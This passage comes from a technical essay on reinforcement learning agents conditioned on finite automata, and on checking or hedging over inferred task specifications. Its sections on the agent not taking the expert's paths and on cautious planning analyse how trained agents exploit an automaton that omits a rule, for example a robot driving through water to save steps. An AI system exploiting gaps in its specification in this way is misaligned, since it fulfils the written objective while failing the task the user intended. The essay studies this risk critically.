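3. A program advances the DFA by that event, so that the state it reaches becomes the new start state. The program then removes unreachable states and merges equivalent ones.
4. If the DFA now accepts everything, the agent gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends. If it rejects everything, the reward is −1 and the episode also ends. Otherwise the reward is 0.

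A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, multiplies the final reward once for every step taken, so faster successes are worth more.

When the robot drives into water, the DFA's start state changes from "dry" to "wet", and the new DFA describes the remaining task, which is to dry off and then recharge, without touching lava. The policy needs no memory of the robot getting wet, because the DFA it receives already reflects this.

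In this setup, a task that has been accepted stays accepted. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption explicitly. The robot's first proper recharge therefore ends the episode, and the four readings of what happens if it drives into water afterwards become the same task. The ambiguity remains, since a real robot still has to do something after it recharges.

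The assumption also rules out some ways of splitting a task. "Avoid lava" accepts the empty sequence, so a separate automaton for it would count as complete before the robot moved. A designer has to merge it with the recharging rule first.

### Sampling tasks to train on

An agent that starts by acting at random rarely completes a long task, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. In a 2023 workshop paper, Yalcinkaya and three colleagues addressed this by changing the task in hindsight. After an episode, they derived an automaton from the events that had occurred and trained the policy as though that automaton had been the task.

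The 2024 paper instead trains on a family of random DFAs called reach-avoid derived (RAD). To move from one state to a chosen next state, an agent has to reach an event that leads there while avoiding events that lead elsewhere. Every path through a DFA is a chain of such steps, so an agent that can handle these chains should handle much of what other DFAs require. The sampler builds each DFA in three stages.

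1. It draws the length of a chain from a geometric distribution. With the setting in the paper, each additional step is half as likely.
2. For each state and symbol, it leaves the state unchanged with probability 0.9. Otherwise the symbol either advances the chain or causes permanent failure, with equal probability.
3. It mutates the DFA several times by redirecting a random transition to a random state. After each mutation it removes any edges out of the accepting state and minimises the DFA, rejecting mutations that leave only one state.

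The mutations add branches, loops and shortcuts to a plain chain. They could produce the four-state automaton for the robot's task from the chain "touch water, then a drying tile", with lava always fatal and recharging fatal once the robot is wet. One mutation would make recharging from the start state lead to acceptance, and another would make drying lead back to the start.

### From a diagram to a list of numbers

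A policy network takes numbers as input, so an encoder turns the DFA into a vector, called an embedding. Yalcinkaya and colleagues used a graph attention network, which repeatedly updates each node's vector using a weighted combination of its neighbours' vectors. They reversed the DFA's edges so that information about acceptance and failure flows back towards the start state. If the task consists of several DFAs that must all accept, their start states feed into a shared "and" node, whose 32-number vector represents the whole task.

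Learning to read DFAs and move around a map at the same time proved too hard, so the researchers first trained the encoder in an artificial world with no map, where the agent only chooses the next event. They then froze the encoder and trained the policy.

They tested this in Letterworld, a 7×7 grid with 12 letters, each appearing twice, and a limit of 75 moves. With the frozen encoder, policies completed over 95% of randomly sampled RAD tasks. Policies without the pretraining barely learned. Freezing the encoder also cut training time by about 20% compared with continuing to train it.

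### What "provably correct" proves

Nothing in the 2024 method guaranteed that different tasks would get different embeddings. If two tasks share an embedding, the policy can't distinguish them and has to treat them alike. The 2025 paper addresses this by defining a distance between DFAs:

d(A, B) = max over events a of [ |R(A, a) − R(B, a)| + γ · d(A/a, B/a) ]

Here R(A, a) is the reward when event a occurs under DFA A, and A/a is what remains of A afterwards. The distance is zero exactly when the two DFAs represent the same task. For example, the robot's task and a version that lacks the rule about drying off give the same reward for any first event. But if the first event is water and the second is recharging, the second reward is −1 under the correct version and 1 under the other, so their distance is at least 2γ.

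Yalcinkaya and colleagues scale each embedding to length 1 and train the encoder so that the distances between embeddings satisfy this equation. They prove that an encoder at the optimum gives two DFAs the same embedding if and only if the DFAs represent the same task. A policy given only the embeddings can then do as well as one given the DFAs themselves.

The theorem assumes that the encoder is large enough and that training reaches the optimum, which the authors say usually happens but isn't guaranteed. The proof also seems to have a gap. Two unit vectors are at most 2 apart, but the equation puts the DFA that accepts everything and the one that rejects everything 2/(1 − γ) apart, because their rewards differ by 2 at every event. No encoder that outputs unit vectors can satisfy that. Ending the comparison once either task is decided would remove this conflict, but the proof would still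 have to show that unit vectors with all the required distances exist.

A policy only needs embeddings that differ enough to act on, and the experiments give some evidence that these do. After training on DFAs with up to ten states, the encoder gave each distinct DFA in the test sample its own embedding, including some with 11 to 20 states. But the test counted two embeddings as different if they were more than about 10⁻⁸ apart, and a policy could hardly use such a small difference. Policies also learned faster with the new embeddings than with the 2024 ones, which is better evidence.

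The paper also proves that an agent can learn the whole problem with a number of suboptimal steps polynomial in the number of possible tasks. With ten states and four symbols, there are up to 10³² transition tables even when the accepting and failed states are fixed, so this bound is little help in estimating how long training takes.

Like CEDAR's exact intersection of automata, these results don't guarantee that the DFA is the one the user intended.

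### Larger and unfamiliar automata

An inferred DFA may look quite different from the training tasks, so the policies need to generalise. They did this well in the 2024 experiments. The encoder had trained on at most five DFAs at once, but it handled combinations of ten in the artificial event world with nearly 100% success. One Letterworld policy that was trained only on one-step tasks, up to five at a time, completed about 90% of tasks from the full RAD distribution.

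Larger tasks were harder for teams of agents. In *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2026, first released November 2025) gave each agent its own DFA on a map where one agent must stand on a button to open a door for another. Every agent sees the whole map and its teammates' current DFAs. The team succeeds only if every agent completes its task. Each agent also gets a reward for completing its own task, in a form that doesn't change which team policy is best. Without this extra reward, every version of the method got stuck at poor solutions.

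Advancing the DFA at each step also helped the policies in these experiments. Policies that received only the original DFAs and had to track progress with their own memory never exceeded 50% success on the two-agent maps. With advancing DFAs and pretrained embeddings, policies completed 82% of RAD tasks on one of these maps when the tasks had up to five states, as in training. When the limit rose to ten states, success fell to 52%.

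The encoder had already seen DFAs with up to ten states, so unfamiliar embeddings probably don't explain the whole drop. The policy had trained only on smaller tasks, and longer tasks give it more chances to make mistakes. Pretrained embeddings did not always help. On the same map, policies that learned their own embeddings did slightly better, at 86%, but on the corresponding four-agent map they reached only 57%, compared with 74% for policies with pretrained embeddings.

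*Tensorized Automata* (Balakrishnan, Trivedi and Chaudhuri, 2026), posted in November, addresses tasks whose DFAs are too large to encode directly. It uses alternating automata, which can keep several obligations active at once. For "visit a and b in either order", such an automaton keeps one obligation for each letter and drops it when that letter occurs, so it doesn't need a state for every combination. The method stores sets of obligations in 16 slots, and each event updates the active slots through a matrix multiplication. The policy receives a fixed embedding of the task and the average of the active slots' vectors.

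The policies were trained on 139 tasks in a 9×9 room and tested on 32 new ones. The table compares a policy that receives the task with one that receives zeros instead.

| States in the smallest DFA | Test tasks | Success without the task | Success with the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 17 | 51.3% | 65.1% |
| 11 to 32 | 11 | 70.9% | 88.0% |
| 33 to 128 | 4 | 85.0% | 99.4% |

The 99.4% on huge automata comes from only four tasks, and a policy that isn't given the task already completes them 85% of the time. A DFA can have many states and still accept most of the sequences an agent is likely to produce. The gap is much wider when the agent gets a reward of −1 for rejection in training. The policy without the task then falls to 38.1% on these four tasks, while the policy with it gets 96.9%. So the method does use the task, but the table doesn't show that it works better on larger ones.

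The number of events a task requires seems to be a better guide to its difficulty. In Letterworld, the success rate was 87.2% with RAD embeddings and 70.2% with embeddings from the new method. The rates were almost equal, at 95% and 93%, for tasks that two events can complete, but fell to 74% and 42% for tasks needing four or five. Balakrishnan and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, and the second group contains only seven tasks.

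### Tasks that don't fit the map

A correct DFA is useless on a map where the agent can't complete it. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues studied this problem in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), using reward machines in grids of rooms, doors and keys. When they sampled tasks and maps independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. For instance, a task might require opening a red door on a map that has none.

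Their system, ATLAS, chooses tasks and maps together. It scores each task-map pair by estimating how much better an agent could do on it, comparing the best result so far with the current policy's expected result. A pair scores low if it is impossible, because no attempt succeeds, or if it is easy, because the policy already does well on it. ATLAS keeps the high-scoring pairs for training, and some versions also create new pairs by changing the map, the task or both.

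When the researchers drew tasks and maps independently, policies trained on random samples solved almost nothing, and ATLAS did far better. But when they built each task only from objects on its map, 83.4% of the pairs were solvable, and both approaches solved about 92% of the hand-designed test problems. ATLAS is therefore mainly useful when solvable pairs are rare. Training on tasks with several branches instead of a single chain lowered success on the hand-designed problems by about 35%, which matters here because the robot's task also branches.

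ATLAS removes impossible tasks from training, but an inferred DFA can still be impossible on the user's map. If water is fatal under the DFA and surrounds the charger, for example, the robot has no acceptable route. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues don't study what a policy should do in that case, and an agent that keeps trying might do something harmful that the DFA doesn't cover.

### When the automaton is wrong

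These success rates all measure how often the agent fulfils the true automaton, which is also the one it was trained to follow. A user with an inferred DFA needs to know how often the agent would fulfil the task they meant. The bound below follows from elementary probability and is not a result from the papers above.

Let D be the DFA that the agent receives and T the true task. Every path that fails T either fails D too or is one that D accepts. Therefore

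P(path fails T) ≤ P(path fails D) + P(D accepts the path and T rejects it)

The last term is the rate of false success. Suppose the agent fails the given DFA in 2% of runs and has a false success in another 10%. Every false success is a failure at the true task, so the agent fails that task in between 10% and 12% of runs, depending on how many of the 2% that D rejects fulfill T.

Better training reduces failures on D, which the experiments above measure. If these failures fell to zero but the false-success rate stayed at 10%, the agent would still fail the true task in 10% of runs. The bound also assumes that the labelling function identifies events correctly. If it might not, the probability of at least one labelling error on the path must be added to the bound.

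An automaton that is too strict causes a different problem. Suppose D treats water as fatal but is otherwise correct. Every path that D accepts also fulfils T, so the agent can't have a false success. But if the wind pushes the robot into water, the DFA becomes the one that rejects everything. Training episodes end at that point, so the policy has never learned what to do next. The robot may not drive to the drying station, even though it could still complete the true task.

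### The agent doesn't take the expert's paths

The false-success rate depends on both the DFA and the paths the agent takes. For example, the DFA "recharge and avoid lava" omits the drying rule. The expert enters water only after an accidental slip and then always dries off, so this DFA and the true task both accept every completed demonstration. The false-success rate on the expert's paths is therefore zero.

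Suppose an agent follows the same DFA on a map where the charger is five steps away through water and eight steps away by a dry route. With γ at 0.99, success is worth 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951 by the wet route and 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.923 by the dry one. The difference is small, but an agent that maximises its expected reward takes the wet route every time. If it fails to reach the charger in 2% of runs, its false-success rate is 98%, and it never fulfils the true task.

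This DFA's error rate was thus zero on the expert's recordings, 7.8% on random sequences of three events, and 98% on the agent's runs. On a map without water, the same agent would never break the missing rule. A low error rate on demonstrations or random sequences is therefore a poor predictor of how often an agent will go wrong.

A bound on the expert's false-success rate carries over to the agent only if the two behave similarly enough. If the agent is at most C times as likely as the expert to take any given path, its false-success rate is at most C times the expert's. Suppose the expert forgets to dry off in one run out of 1,000. With C = 50, the agent's rate could be as high as 5%. For an agent that always takes the wet route, C has to be at least 1,000, so the bound is at least 100% and therefore useless. If the expert never forgets, no finite C works for such an agent.

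Better training can make this worse. A poorly trained agent might cross a drying tile by accident, or take the dry route because it hasn't discovered the other one. A well-trained agent finds the shortest path that the DFA accepts. The multi-agent experiments by Yalcinkaya and colleagues include a harmless example. One agent had to reach either token 0 or tokens 1 and 5 in that order. Its teammate, which had no task of its own, held a door open so that the agent could reach token 0 and skip the longer option. The DFA allowed this shortcut, but the two agents would have cooperated just as well to exploit it if someone had added it by mistake.

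### An experiment still to run

None of the five papers on these policies tests how well an agent performs the intended task when it is given an inferred or deliberately damaged DFA. Yalcinkaya and colleagues warned in 2024 that "subtle changes to the automaton can result in very different tasks", but they treated this as a difficulty for the encoder. The experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues come closer, because the 16 slots can represent a task imperfectly. But the true DFA still determines the rewards in training, so the policy can learn to compensate for such imperfections. It can't learn to compensate for a rule missing from the DFA that determines its rewards.

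Researchers could test this directly with existing tools. They could take a policy trained on RAD tasks, apply one random mutation to a new DFA, give the policy the mutated DFA, and score its paths against both the mutated DFA and the original. This would separate paths that fail the mutated DFA from paths that satisfy it but fail the original. Random mutations would probably understate the problem, though, because learning from demonstrations tends to miss rules about situations the expert avoided. A more realistic test would use DFAs inferred by DISS or L∗LM, on maps where breaking the missing rule saves time.

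## Checking a learned specification, or acting on several at once

Before an agent acts on an inferred automaton, a user can read it or answer questions that would expose its mistakes. The agent can also try to satisfy several candidate tasks at once. For written instructions, some translation methods come with a statistical guarantee. Researchers have studied these safeguards mostly for temporal-logic formulas, but many of the results are relevant to automata because a program can convert any temporal-logic formula about finite sequences into a DFA that accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy it.

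### Can people find the mistake by reading?

A small DFA looks like a flowchart, and researchers often give this as a reason for learning one. Baert and colleagues expected domain experts to find their automata easy to understand and adjust. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence behind such claims. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable to people. Three cited supporting social-science research, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the authors.

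Siu and colleagues then tested it on 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems). Each participant saw 30 specifications for a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. Each specification restricted the blue team's paths, and the participant judged whether every permitted path would win. They could answer "valid", "invalid because no path satisfies the specification" or "invalid because blue can lose". The specifications used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numbers and time windows to temporal logic, so a rule might require a coordinate to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.

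Participants saw each specification as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Their average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants preferred the English text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy.

Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but they also usually accepted ones that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning path and stopped once they found it. A permitted path that loses corresponds to a false success by an agent, which satisfies the inferred DFA but not the intended task. Participants therefore did worst on the kind of error that a reader of an inferred DFA most needs to find. Those familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were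 just as confident when wrong as when right.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to make people check specifications more carefully. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. Two of the three groups had to draw paths before answering. They needed three permitted paths that won to answer "valid", and one permitted path that lost to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, software also checked that the paths were permitted. That group got 67% right, compared with 66% for the group that drew paths without the check and 62% for the group that drew none. The differences weren't significant. Guessing would have scored 50% here, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 45% from the first study, where participants had three options.

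Neither study included a DFA, and there is reason to expect people to do better with a small one. The formulas had between 17 and 97 symbols, and readers had to compare coordinates and time windows with a map. The robot's automaton has 16 table cells, and readers can easily trace a sequence through it. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed a study by Greenman and colleagues, in which people trained in temporal logic judged whether single sequences satisfied a formula. They were right more often, though their training and the simpler choice of answers could explain part of the difference.

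But tracing a sequence only shows whether the automaton accepts that sequence (a membership query). To check the whole automaton, the user has to think of a sequence it gets wrong, and users probably tend to stop at the first success whatever the notation. A diagram can make a mistake harder to find, because drawings of automata often leave out edges from a state to itself. If an automaton wrongly allows lava after recharging, as some of those from DISS did, the user of such a drawing has to notice that an arrow is missing.

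Even someone who reads the diagram without error can't find a rule about an event that isn't in the alphabet, because the diagram contains no sign of that event.

Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is right and showing them examples of behaviour a specification allows. Some interactive methods combine these ideas by showing the user only examples on which the candidates disagree.

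### Asking about the right sequence

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes an earlier system by Gavran and colleagues that starts from one example of a robot's task and a sentence describing it. A solver produces a small set of candidate formulas, and the user judges behaviours that distinguish them.

Suppose the robot's user writes "recharge and avoid lava" and demonstrates one dry drive to the charger. The candidates might be:

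- **Basic:** recharge and avoid lava.
- **Drying:** also dry off before recharging.
- **No water:** also never touch water before recharging.

In all three, water no longer matters once the robot has recharged. A program can find a question that separates "basic" from "drying" by running the two automata side by side and searching for the shortest sequence that only one of them accepts. It can skip sequences that begin with lava, because both automata have then failed for good. After recharge, the two behave identically, and the event drying leaves both in their start states. Water leaves "basic" where it was but moves "drying" to its wet state. If the next event is recharge, "basic" accepts and "drying" fails. The question is therefore whether (water, recharge) fulfils the task. These candidates disagree on no other sequence of up to two events.

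If the user says no, the program rules out "basic". It can then ask about (water, drying, recharge), and a "yes" leaves only "drying". With two answers, the user has supplied a rule that was in neither the sentence nor the demonstration. L∗LM chooses its questions in much the same way, but asks a language model instead of the user.

Roy and Huang's own learner starts with a much longer list of every formula up to a given size and depth, except for some redundant ones. In their experiments, the list had up to 5.1 million candidates. Each answer removes the formulas that contradict it. In one example, a service robot has to deliver each object before it picks up the next. The learner found this rule after the user had labelled 16 sequences when it was given a hint that a delivery must follow each pickup, and after 20 without the hint.

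The learner identified all 36 target formulas when it compared its current guess with every remaining alternative. After ten initial labels, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels when it could ask about any sequence and 2.5 when it asked only about sequences possible in a given environment. A person could easily answer that many questions, but in these experiments a program that knew the target gave all the answers.

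If the learner asks only about sequences that can occur in the current environment, it can't distinguish two formulas that differ only on other sequences, and the difference may matter when the robot moves somewhere else. Demonstrations from a single environment have the same limitation, but a user can answer a question about lava even if the current map has none.

As a final check, the learner can request labels for new random sequences. If the labels of all P sequences agree with its formula, the formula's error rate is at most ln(20)/P with 95% confidence, which is 5% for 60 sequences. This bound applies only to the distribution the sequences were drawn from, and an agent's runs may follow a very different one.

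The approach depends on the list of candidates, because the program asks only about sequences on which they disagree. Suppose the user also thinks the robot must never recharge while wet, even if it has recharged before. All three candidates above accept (recharge, water, recharge), so the program never asks about it. The user can answer every question correctly and still end up with the wrong task. Roy and Huang raise this objection to the earlier system's restricted list. Their own guarantee requires the target to be within the size limit, and in their experiments they set that limit to one more than the target's true size, which a real user wouldn't know.

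### Asking which of two is better

People may find it easier to compare two sequences than to label one. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which comparisons led to fewer mistakes, and its learner asks the user for both labels and comparisons. The method assumes that the user never prefers a failure to a success, so when the user prefers one sequence to another, the learner discards every candidate specification that rejects the preferred one and accepts the other.

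A preference between two sequences can reveal less than one might expect. Suppose the user prefers (water, drying, recharge) to (water, recharge). This doesn't rule out "basic", which has no drying rule and accepts both sequences, because a user may prefer one success to another. Comparing (water, recharge) with (water), which leaves the robot wet and uncharged, would be more useful. If the user prefers (water), that rules out "basic", which accepts (water, recharge) and rejects (water). But both sequences fail the user's task, and the user may not be able to say which is worse.

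Ameesh Shah and colleagues tested their learner on this task, starting from the rules that the robot must recharge and avoid lava. A version of L∗ needed 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries to find the drying rule. Their learner could use fewer membership queries, but it needed roughly two extra comparisons for each one it saved.

Replacing a label often took more comparisons on the seven Tomita grammars. When the researchers weighted a label eight times as heavily as a comparison, the learner needed 4.2 labels and 9.1 comparisons for grammar 5, compared with 11.4 labels when it asked for labels alone. For grammar 4, it saved 9.8 labels but needed 84.3 comparisons. With that weighting, using comparisons reduced the weighted total of queries for five of the grammars and increased it for the other two. The answers again came from programs, and for the Tomita grammars the researchers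 had designed the preferences to be informative.

The learner can also handle some wrong answers. If a user prefers one sequence to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, at least one answer must be wrong, and the learner drops answers until the rest are consistent. It can't detect mistakes that are consistent with each other. A user who has forgotten about the drying rule will call (water, recharge) a success and rank other sequences accordingly, so the answers won't contradict each other. Human counterexamples, such as those in CEDAR, carry the same risk.

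### Acting on several candidates

If nobody is available to answer questions, an agent can keep several candidates and choose actions that suit as many of them as possible. To do this sensibly, it needs to know how plausible each candidate is. Bayesian inference provides these weights:

P(task | demonstrations) ∝ P(task) · P(demonstrations | task)

The first factor on the right is the task's probability before any demonstrations, and the second is the probability of the demonstrations if the expert were pursuing that task. In 2018, Ankit Shah and colleagues used this approach to infer temporal-logic formulas from demonstrations of people setting a dinner table. DISS weighs its candidates in a similar way, but it searches for automata with low energy, whereas the 2018 method produced a probability distribution over formulas.

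Suppose the robot's task is either "basic", with a prior probability of 0.7 because it is shorter, or "drying", with 0.3. In the only demonstration, the robot drives to the charger on a map without water. This is equally probable under both tasks, so the weights stay at 0.7 and 0.3. If the robot had instead slipped into water and taken a detour to dry off, and this was 20 times as probable under "drying" as under "basic", the weight of "drying" would rise to about 90%.

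In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2019) propose four ways to act on such weights. Each candidate adds 1 to the agent's reward if the agent satisfies it and subtracts 1 if not.

- **Most likely:** only the candidate with the highest weight counts.
- **Maximum coverage:** all candidates count equally.
- **Minimum regret:** each candidate counts in proportion to its weight.
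- **Chance constrained:** the agent keeps the likeliest candidates until their weights add up to at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk. These count in proportion to their weights, and it ignores the rest.

On the map from the previous section, the robot can reach the charger in five steps through water or in eight by a dry route. The wet route satisfies only "basic", while the dry one satisfies both candidates.

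| Criterion | Reward, wet route | Reward, dry route |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum coverage | 0 | 2 |
| Minimum regret | 0.4 | 1 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Where the rewards are equal, the robot will go through the water if it has even a slight preference for speed. If "drying" is the true task, it fails every time, although it made a reasonable guess about what the user wanted. Under the other criteria, it takes three more steps and succeeds whichever candidate is right. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) uses the same weights in an example with a plate, a bowl and a fork, where the robot best fits its beliefs by placing the plate, then the bowl, and leaving the fork alone.

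The robot's caution depends on the weights. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an agent that minimises regret takes the dry route only if "drying" has a weight above about 1.5%. With weights as lopsided as the size formula in DISS can produce, the agent would ignore the less probable reading of a task if respecting it took even one extra step.

Sometimes no behaviour satisfies every candidate specification. In an example by Ankit Shah and colleagues, two candidates with weights of 0.05 and 0.15 forbid a place that a third, with a weight of 0.8, requires the agent to visit. Maximum coverage satisfies the first two because they outnumber the third, while minimum regret satisfies the third. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the candidates come from different experts, and minimum regret when they come from demonstrations.

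Keeping several candidate DFAs can also help after an accident. An agent whose only DFA treats water as fatal has no goal left once it gets wet. If it also keeps a candidate that allows for drying off, it still gets a reward for drying off and recharging.

In the table-setting task, a robot had to place eight objects, three of them in a fixed order because they were stacked. The researchers used the weights inferred from 30 demonstrations, which were the most uncertain weights available. These weights covered 25 formulas, and the true formula was only the fourth most likely. The table gives the number of runs in which the robot broke the true formula's ordering rule, and the number of different orders it used in simulation.

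| Criterion | Formulas used | Violations, 20 robot runs | Violations, 20,000 simulated runs | Different orders, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering constraints, and the robot that followed it broke that constraint in half of the simulated runs. With δ at 0.3, the robot used only the three most likely formulas, which didn't include the true one. It still satisfied the constraint in more than 99.9% of runs, probably because the three formulas together contained the constraints it needed. A robot can therefore do a task correctly without having the true formula among its candidates, provided that each constraint it needs appears in at least one formula it uses.

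The cautious policies used fewer of the 6,720 valid orders, and planning for them took more computation. The automaton that tracked all 25 formulas had 3,025 states, compared with 193 for the automaton that tracked only the most likely formula. Combined with the 256 possible arrangements of the table, the larger automaton gave 774,400 states to plan over. In the worst case, the automaton grows exponentially with the number of candidate formulas.

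None of the criteria protects against a rule that is missing from every candidate. If the robot's list contained only variants of "basic" that differ in what happens after recharging, all of them would accept the wet route. The robot would drive through the water under any of the four criteria, and the candidates' agreement might give the user false confidence.

### A promised success rate for translations

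*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translates written instructions into temporal logic and lets the user choose how often the translation must be correct. It builds the formula one piece at a time. Each piece is either an operator, such as "eventually", or a basic statement, such as "the robot picks up box 1". Language models propose the pieces, and conformal prediction, a statistical technique, determines when their answers are too uncertain to use.

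The method first needs a calibration set of instructions whose correct formulas are known. In this example, the set has 200 instructions and the target is 95%.

1. At each step of each calibration instruction, two language models propose the next piece ten times each. For each model, the program records what share of the valid answers were the correct piece.
2. For each instruction, the program keeps the lowest of these shares across all steps and both models.
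3. It sets a threshold that at least 191 of the 200 lowest shares reach.
4. For a new instruction, it considers only pieces whose share reaches the threshold.

If the new instruction comes from the same source as the calibration set, its lowest share is equally likely to take any rank among the 201. It therefore reaches the threshold with probability at least 191/201, or just over 95%. When it does, the correct piece is among the options at every step.

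More than one piece can reach the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.3 and GPT-4o generates "eventually" six times and "until" four times, both reach it. The program then queries a second model, DeepSeek-V3, and keeps only the pieces that reach the threshold for both models. If several are left, the user chooses. If none is left, or the user sees that the right piece is missing, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

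In tests on delivery tasks, the success rates were close to the targets, at 94.4% for a target of 95% and 99.2% for a target of 99%. The program never asked the user for help at the 95% target, and asked in 4% of tasks at the 99% target. Without the second model, it would have asked in 36.5% of tasks. GPT-4o alone, always using its most frequent answer, translated 87.4% of instructions correctly. Many of the errors were misplaced brackets, which would probably be less common with newer models.

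The promised 95% is an average over instructions. Of the 1,000 instructions in the dataset, 195 were hard, meaning that their formulas needed more than four basic statements. A method that translated only 74% of these correctly would still reach 95% overall if it translated all the others correctly. The percentage also refers to translations, whereas the error bound in the previous section concerns an agent's runs, so a user whose instruction is among the 5% may get a robot that fails every time.

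The guarantee no longer holds when the instructions differ from those used for calibration. Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated the method on delivery tasks and tested it on communication, human-robot interaction and exploration. Only 79.5% of the translations were right with a target of 95%, and only 84.5% with a target of 99%. The program asked the user for help in just 3.5% and 6% of these tasks, so it produced most of its wrong translations without asking. The guarantee also assumes that the user picks the correct piece whenever it is offered. The options are parts of an unfinished formula, and the studies of people reading temporal logic suggest that many users would struggle to choose between them.

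Ambiguous instructions are also a problem. One instruction in the dataset told the robot to stay out of a region until reaching a certain street "while delivering" a pass. Sundarsingh and colleagues note that the delivery could start at any time or only once the robot has reached the street. They chose the first reading and counted the second as an error. If the calibration set gave "dry off before recharging" one reading, the method would be calibrated to that reading even for a user who meant another.

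The method also can't recover a rule that the user left out, even if it translates every word correctly.
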